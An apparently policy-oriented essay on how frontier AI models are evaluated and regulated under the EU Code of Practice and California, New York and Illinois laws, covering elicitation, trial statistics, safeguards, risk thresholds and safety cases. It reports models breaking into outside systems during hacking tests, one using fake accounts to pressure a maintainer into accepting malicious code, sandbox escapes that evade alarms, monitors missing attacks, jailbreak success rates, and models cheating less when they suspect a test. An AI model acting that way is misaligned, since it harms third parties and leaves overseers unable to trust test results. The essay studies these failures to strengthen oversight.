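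Evaluation methods can change between a test and a release, or soon after the release. Suppose a developer finishes its hacking tests in February and releases the model in April. In March, researchers publish a way of organising agents that doubles their success on the same tasks. The February tests were up to date when the developer ran them, but the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation in the assessment that supports the release, so the developer should at least repeat the most important tests with the new method. If researchers published the method in May, the developer might still have to update its report, because a material improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason to do so. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update but doesn't specify a number of days.

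The rules are harder to apply when a better method exists only inside a rival company. That method may be at the forefront of research, but it would be unfair to penalise a developer for not using something it could not have known about. The sensible reading covers only methods that are public or that others have offered to share. This would fit the Code's encouragement to share evaluation methods, but it would also give companies a small reason to keep good tests secret, so that the AI Office could not expect everyone to use them.

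Under the Code, the effort put into an evaluation should also be proportionate to the risk. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators lack methods for deciding when they can justifiably require an evaluation, and may therefore protect the public too little or burden companies too much. In the hospital case, quadrupling the number of participants would halve the width of the confidence interval. The larger study would be justified if its result could change the decision to release the model, but wasteful if even the lowest estimate were already unacceptable.

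### Evaluation standards published in 2025 and 2026

Standards could narrow these arguments by giving companies and officials a common reference. A harmonised European standard would be the most useful legally, because a provider that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity. As of December 2026, no such standard appears to exist for evaluating frontier models. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

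Most of the available documents come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released for comment in January 2026. The guide covers choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. For the hospital case, it would help with automatic hacking tasks but not with the human study.

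In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises external evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, check for leaked test questions and compare automatic scores with human judgements. It adds that evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way, but may need to prompt each model differently to find the limits of its ability.

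The network's guide is the closest thing to an international account of good elicitation, and the AI Office may give it some weight because the EU is a member of the network. But the guide excludes tests of safeguards and human uplift studies, and it leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. These topics are the main parts of the hospital case. The guide also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

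*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), another NIST publication, presents a method that estimates how hard each question is and separates the sources of variation in a score. This makes the score's uncertainty clearer. The method would help developers apply the Code's test for similarly safe models, because they need to know whether a difference of, for example, two points between models reflects the models' abilities or chance.

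For uplift studies, the best match is *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by the research organisation RAND. It collects practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the three qualities that Appendix 3 requires. A developer could use these practices to plan the hospital study, though RAND calls them preliminary suggestions, not a standard.

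Other NIST projects are more general. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST has also outlined a broad testing standard meant to work with current and future standards from ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. Even a voluntary international standard would have some effect in California and New York, because developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate such standards.

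Researchers have also written a checklist for the reports themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, and gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), applied the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025 to find details that would help readers understand the results. A similar checklist for hacking tests would make public summaries much easier to compare, but it would not improve the tests, since a company can describe a poor test clearly.

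A developer that wants to turn these requirements into a policy can copy the model safety framework that METR (2025) has put in the public domain. It has sections on qualified teams, adequate resources, suitable tests and rigorous methods. In California, a large developer that adopted the text as its framework would have to comply with it, so a voluntary document would become enforceable against that company.

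According to Wilson Sonsini, a designated federal standard could replace Illinois's rules on both risk assessment and incident reporting, while in California and New York it can replace only the rules on incident reporting. NIST's current guides would not qualify, because they are voluntary and do not require audits.

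## What a test result can and cannot show

Even after careful testing, a developer usually asks a regulator to accept that the risk of a model doing something dangerous in use is low because it did not do so in tests. Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that manages companies' computer networks, and worries that the agent might break into outside systems. It runs 300 trials, sees no break-ins and concludes that the risk is low.

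That conclusion depends on four premises:

- the tests resemble the way people will use the agent;
- the testers brought out its full ability;
- the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use;
- the sample of trials was large enough.

If the developer claims that the agent *cannot* break into a network, the main worry is that a skilled user with better tools might succeed where the testers failed. If the developer claims only that the agent *would not* do so, the main worry is that it behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

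Bad results need much less evidence than good ones. A single break-in during a test proves that the agent can break in, however few trials there were.

### How much 300 clean trials prove

If the agent's true chance of breaking into an outside system is p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials, meaning trials without a break-in, is (1 − p)^300. When p is 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately this bound.

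At a rate of 1%, there would be about 10,000 break-ins if customers used the agent a million times in similar conditions. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one break-in per million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a break-in.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the developer wrote only ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has effectively tested ten situations, and the upper bound is about 26% of situations, not 1%.

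The developer must also notice every failure. If its scoring software catches only half of the break-ins, the bound doubles to about 2%. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had this problem when it counted how often models cheat in its evaluations. It refined its monitoring software several times but still treats its counts as lower bounds because the software may miss some cases.

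A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins at outside organisations that it disclosed in July. If each break-in occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), even that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe.

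### When use differs from the tests

The developer can claim only that the agent breaks into outside systems less than about 1% of the time in situations like those in the trials. Suppose the agent could complete every task in the trials, but 5% of customers' tasks are impossible, and the agent breaks into an outside system in 40% of those cases. A million uses would then lead to 50,000 × 0.4 = 20,000 break-ins, twice the 10,000 expected at a 1% rate. Running three million more trials with possible tasks would not reveal the problem.

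Real failure rates vary greatly with the situation. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Nobody was harmed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

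A developer that had tested the same model only on office work, or only without internet access, could have run hundreds of trials without seeing this behavior. The 21% rate is also a poor forecast for ordinary customers, because most of them will never ask a model to hack anything.

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. In Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

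Misuse makes the premise even harder to defend, because criminals don't pick situations at random. If a model's safeguards fail for one odd phrasing in 100,000, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may search for it, use it repeatedly and share it with others.

### How much ability the testers brought out

UK AISI has measured how much a tester's effort can change a result. It gave an agent built on a fairly small open model 30 routine cloud-computing jobs, each with a secret harmful task such as switching off two-factor authentication. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, monitored everything the agent wrote and did. With ordinary prompting, the monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of the successful harmful actions. When the researchers changed only how they prepared the attacks, it missed up to 23% (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

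The worst miss rate was at least 46 times as high as in the standard test, even though the agent was no more capable. A developer that stopped after the standard test could have truthfully reported that its monitor caught more than 99% of attacks.

A test result also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on two simulated networks. A newer version of the model completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A tester who allowed only one or two attempts could easily have recorded the harder network as unsolved. UK AISI had already tested an earlier version of the same model, so a result can go out of date while the product keeps its name.

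Poor tools can lower a model's test score. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2's help with difficult biology by giving people 16 hours to work on a project with it. In one project, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also complained of serious operational problems, which Anthropic traced partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A group with better software might have scored higher, but the result can't show by how much.

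Sometimes the tasks are too easy to reveal a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not set a bound without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

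No tester can prove that a better method doesn't exist. A developer can only show that it tried at least as hard as the people it is worried about, which is roughly what the EU's Code of Practice requires.

### When models recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual if it notices that it is being tested, and models increasingly notice when they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

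Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and said that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (reported by Pogorelec, 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The 96% figure does not by itself show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test. If it had the same suspicion just as often in real conversations, and acted the same way throughout, its test results would still be a good guide to its behavior in real use. Testers have more reason to worry if models can tell tests from real use. In another study, on sabotage of safety research, UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to.

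In another part of its December research, UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs overall. When it tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alarm 45% of the time. If its refusal rate in that sandbox was also 64%, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). A regulator could reasonably find the refusals reassuring, but if the model refused partly because it suspected a test, it might refuse less often in real use, and the rate of unnoticed escapes could rise towards 45%.

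A model can suspect that it is being tested without showing it in its answers. Anthropic therefore used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator can't correct a test result without knowing the size and direction of the error.

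A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a staged task that tempts models to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A regulator who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and measured the effect in a single environment. A model that has been told it is being tested may also act differently from one that only guesses it.

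A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated UK AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. In the original incident, however, the people were real, and the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

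Good behaviour is much harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the July incident, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. The scores fit both explanations. Customers will also benefit if the improvement came from training, but they may not if it came from recognising the test.

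Testers can look for clues in a model's written reasoning, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

### Ways to strengthen the argument

Developers and testers have four main replies to these problems, and each helps with different premises.

| Reply | Tests resemble use | Full ability brought out | Same behaviour in tests and use | Large enough sample |
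|---|---|---|---|---|
| More realistic tests | Yes, for situations that testers can stage | No | Partly, until models learn to spot the new tests | No |
| Evidence from deployment | Yes, if later users resemble early ones | Partly, because users find methods that testers missed | Mostly | Yes for common failures, no for rare disasters |
| Interpretability | No | Partly, if it reveals deliberate underperformance | Partly | No |
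| Several methods combined | Depends on the methods | Depends on the methods | Only if suspicion of a test does not affect them all | Depends on the methods |

UK AISI built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models, to make its tests more realistic. In an early trial, four models from 2025 did little better than chance when asked to tell the tool's simulated coding sessions from real ones. This was encouraging, but newer models have succeeded in spotting UK AISI's scenarios, which suggests that testers will have to keep improving their simulations.

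Making a test more realistic can also make it dangerous. An open internet connection made UK AISI's hacking challenge more realistic, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people. UK AISI no longer provides such access by default. Nobody can responsibly stage a real attack on a power grid to see whether a model would take part, so the tests for the worst harms will probably remain the least realistic.

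Evidence from deployment avoids much of this difficulty because it comes from real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on releasing models in stages, collecting live data, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing a model's authorisation. The developer of the network agent could start with a few customers and monitor 30,000 uses. If it saw no break-ins, the upper bound on the break-in rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, or about 100 break-ins per million uses.

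The first customers might be careful companies that the developer had vetted, while later ones might include criminals. Monitoring can miss failures, and it detects the rest only after they have happened. Detecting a failure afterwards is acceptable if it deletes a file, but not if it helps someone release a pathogen.

Records of real events can correct a conclusion that tests seemed to support. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in hacking tests. The incidents happened during evaluations, but they were accidents that the tests were not designed to measure.

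Interpretability most directly addresses the problem of models recognising tests. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) warns that such recognition could directly undermine an evaluation's value as evidence, and argues for giving evaluators access to models' internals. With that access, an evaluator might detect recognition that doesn't appear in the model's written output. If researchers could also suppress the recognition and repeat the test, the change in behaviour would give them the estimate that Cheema wants. But interpretability can't add a situation that the testers forgot, or remove the limits of running only 300 trials.

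Developers already combine methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned behaviour on eight main claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Other claims cover mitigations that would limit the harm if this one were wrong.

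Outside evaluators can also broaden the evidence if they get enough access. METR (2026) used API access and some information from Anthropic to make its September observations about Mythos 5.2. For a broader picture of how far AI is automating Anthropic's research, METR refers readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

Several methods are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). If they all fail in the same cases, such as when the model suspects a test, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third methods add nothing. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. A regulator reading such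 a report should therefore ask which of its claims would still hold if the model had recognised every test.

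## When mitigation is adequate and the remaining risk acceptable

Test results alone cannot determine whether a developer should release a model. In the hospital case, someone still has to decide whether €30 million of extra damage a year is tolerable and whether the safeguards will work. Lawmakers could apply three different standards to that decision.

An absolute limit forbids any risk above a stated level, whatever it would cost to reduce. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a failure that could destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

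The reasonable care standard in US negligence law compares a risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents 0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million of expected damage a year, so a careful company would pay for the safeguard.

The weakest standard requires a developer only to keep to its own published framework.

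The choice of standard can decide whether a model may be released. Suppose a developer estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 that its model will contribute to a disaster, and no affordable safeguard would lower it. A legal limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid the release. Under a reasonable-care standard, the developer could probably go ahead if the model's benefits were large enough. If the standard is the developer's own framework, the answer depends on what the framework says, and a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would rule out very little.

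| Rule | Standard | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risks must be acceptable, by criteria that the developer writes and justifies | The developer, then the AI Office |
| California, New York and Illinois | The developer must follow its own framework | The developer sets the standard; the state checks that it kept to it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care, and no release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A court |
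| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (replaced) | No deployment at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A court |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit, and neither does Article 55 of the AI Act.

Under the duties in SB 1047 or the first RAISE text, which were later dropped, a state could have gone to court because a release was too dangerous. The laws now in place give it no such ground if the company followed its framework and described the risks honestly. Injured people can still sue for negligence, but only after the harm has occurred.

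### The Code's acceptance test

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four listed risks, which include cyber offence. A tier is a level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the current model has reached. Under Commitment 1, the signatory's framework also describes the mitigations each tier would require and gives an estimate of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

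The signatory must then justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The test resembles an absolute limit, except that the company chooses the acceptable level and the AI Office can reject its choice. For example, a developer that set its only hacking tier at "can shut down a continent's power supply" could follow its own framework and still fail the Code's test.

If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add mitigations and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release.

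The decision must include a safety margin because the model may improve after the test, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards.

Suppose a developer's hacking tier begins at a 50% success rate in breaking into a replica of a well-defended company network, and its new model scores 38%. The testers think better elicitation could add 10 points, and they expect further training and new tools to add 8 more before the next test in six months. Adding this 18-point margin brings the score to 56%, which is above the threshold, so the developer must treat the model as already in the tier and apply that tier's mitigations now.

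A developer that allowed only 5 points for each uncertainty would get 48 and stay out of the tier. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, but it tells signatories to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If users had scored 12 points higher with the developer's last two models than its testers did, the AI Office could reasonably reject an allowance of 5.

Testing more often is a legitimate way to shrink the margin. With monthly tests and steady progress, the allowance for progress would fall to about 1.3 points and the total to 49.3, just under the threshold.

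OpenAI applied a non-numerical safety margin in August 2026. Its top level for hacking ability, called Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, so it had taken extra precautions for more than three weeks based on the possibility alone.

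### Safeguards that people will attack

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning as examples. The developer must also consider how it distributes the model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may be safe enough on the company's own servers, where staff can block accounts and fix weaknesses. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing.

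Even with a high refusal rate, an attacker who makes repeated attempts can have a good chance of success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tries ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%.

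Refusals alone would therefore be inadequate for a model this capable. OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous activity. It looks for abuse across high-risk users' conversations, so an attacker who needs ten attempts may lose the account after four. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The AI Office would have to judge these layers together and consider whether one trick could defeat several of them.

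Commitment 6 covers theft and leaks. A signatory names the attackers it intends to withstand, who must include outside criminals and insiders. Under the Code, insider threats include a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. The signatory then applies the listed security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and keeps them in place until it publishes or securely deletes the weights.

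Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The acceptance test in Commitment 4 has no such exception based on what other companies have released. It covers risks "stemming from the model", so a signatory could not easily defend a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous rival model.

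### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the Critical level, is voluntary and sometimes goes further than the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary. A developer that broke only its voluntary policy would not necessarily have broken the framework that California enforces.

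The table compares OpenAI's legal framework with Anthropic's voluntary policy.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | The model significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
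| New biological and chemical weapons | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | The model replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19 |
| Mitigation for these weapons | Safeguards that suit the model's abilities; no release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Named protections, including filters, vetted access, bug bounties and security controls, with wider coverage for new weapons |
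| Hacking | Three tiers; the highest matches the Critical level | No threshold in this policy |

All four weapons thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers, so two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful" or "significant". OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but its framework doesn't list them, and the company makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress.

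Anthropic's list of named protections is easier for an outsider to check than OpenAI's approach, since a filter is either running or not. OpenAI's approach leaves more room to respond to new kinds of attack, but the reader learns little about what a given tier would trigger.

OpenAI's public framework also has an apparent gap. In it, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for this risk, because it thinks monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. That may well be true, but harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four listed risks, and the Code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for unlisted risks. The full version that the AI Office receives may contain more.

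Much of the wording is also very hard to violate. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside experts' views on whether its mitigations are sufficient. If it never asked any experts, a prosecutor still could not show that it had broken this commitment.

### How Anthropic concluded that its risks were low

Anthropic's risk reports show how a developer argues that the remaining risk is small. In 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model to be very low but higher than for earlier models. It weighed the model's much greater capability, its greater autonomy, and the worrying actions it sometimes took to get around obstacles against improvements in Anthropic's monitoring and its tests of the model's behaviour.

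The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant danger with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

In its August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models but kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that the company's best task-based tests had become too easy to reveal the limits of its models.

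The August report also downgraded a verdict from Anthropic's February report. For eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed this when it published the February report. The gap may have done no harm, because contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, but the February verdict had relied on filters that were off for a large group of people.

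An outside review by METR (2026) found a different weakness in the same February report. The section on automated research rated the risk of catastrophe as very low, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating, citing a lack of analytical rigour among other problems. The rating may still be correct, but a regulator should not accept it on the basis of such a poor argument.

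### Whether developers can loosen the standard

Critics of this approach object that the developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the thresholds if they become inconvenient. OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, had already complained that the company did not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work, and had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

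The record of changes gives this objection some support. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had excluded only insiders working for a foreign state. It made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. Two months later, the Code required signatories to include insider threats in their security goals.

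*Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI moved persuasion out of its policy in April 2025 and that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet those recommendations by itself. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

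This argument has some force, but any developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them has to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to force companies to work urgently on mitigations. A company that can postpone its deadline is under much less pressure to do so.

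GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favourable. It describes honesty about a company's constraints as better than commitments the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Developers have also tightened their rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Under a reasonable-care standard, figures like this would matter for every developer, because a court could ask why a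 rival had not taken a precaution that was feasible for OpenAI.

Weakening a framework has different legal effects in California and the EU. In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state holds it to the new version. In the EU, a signatory to the Code must record how and why it changed the framework, send the update to the AI Office, and keep the framework state-of-the-art. The signatory breaks its commitment if the weaker version allows an unacceptable risk. The objection is therefore much stronger against the state laws than against the Code.

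Defenders of self-written standards reply that regulators don't know enough to set the numbers. Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first policy required a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict it. If a leading developer could not measure the margin it had chosen, a state agency would be unlikely to have done better.

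Test scores also go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A law that relied on an ExploitBench score would already need to be amended.

This reply is convincing about test scores but not about harm. California's legislators did not need to know about benchmarks to decide how many casualties or how much damage counts as a catastrophe. They could also have set the highest yearly probability of such an event that the public should have to accept. Showing that a model stays below that limit would be the hard part, because even 300 trials without a failure rule out only fairly high failure rates.

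### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes the argument and the regulator accepts or rejects it. This suits AI because the regulator doesn't have to design the tests or predict which safeguards will work. It needs enough expertise to find flaws in an argument, which is easier than writing one.

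Ortega's "national security case" applies the idea to incident reporting. The same method could support a decision to release the invented model that scored 38%. The developer's main claim might be that, with its safeguards, the model will not significantly increase the number of successful attacks on well-defended networks. It would break this into smaller claims that a reviewer can test:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
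|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot reliably get help with a break-in | Outside experts spent six weeks trying to jailbreak the product | A jailbreak that works on most requests stays open for more than a day |
| Thieves cannot take the weights | A skilled team tried to steal them and failed | An intruder reaches the servers that hold them |
| The model does not attack networks on its own initiative | Staged temptations, and monitoring of real use | The model attacks an outside system without instructions |
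| The safeguards cover all users | A daily automatic count of unfiltered requests | Staff find a group of users without filters |

The last column lists when the developer must reconsider, so both sides know in advance. If a jailbreak has circulated for three days, the developer can't just say that its overall view of the risk has not changed.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The Code doesn't require the signatory to link each claim to its evidence, though doing so would make the weak points much easier to find.

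Anthropic has written arguments of this kind voluntarily. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that it was getting harder to be sure. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which it argued was "very low but not negligible". In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and that third parties decide whether the argument is adequate.

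Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. An AI developer with a release date has a reason to make the same assumption about its model.

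Anthropic's missing filters show how this could happen with AI. A case for the company's models could have described the filters accurately, cited excellent test results and still been wrong, because nobody had checked that the filters were on for the contractors. The table's claim about coverage is meant to catch that mistake, but developers will not think of every such claim. A reviewer therefore has to look for missing claims, and needs access to the developer's systems to check the ones included.

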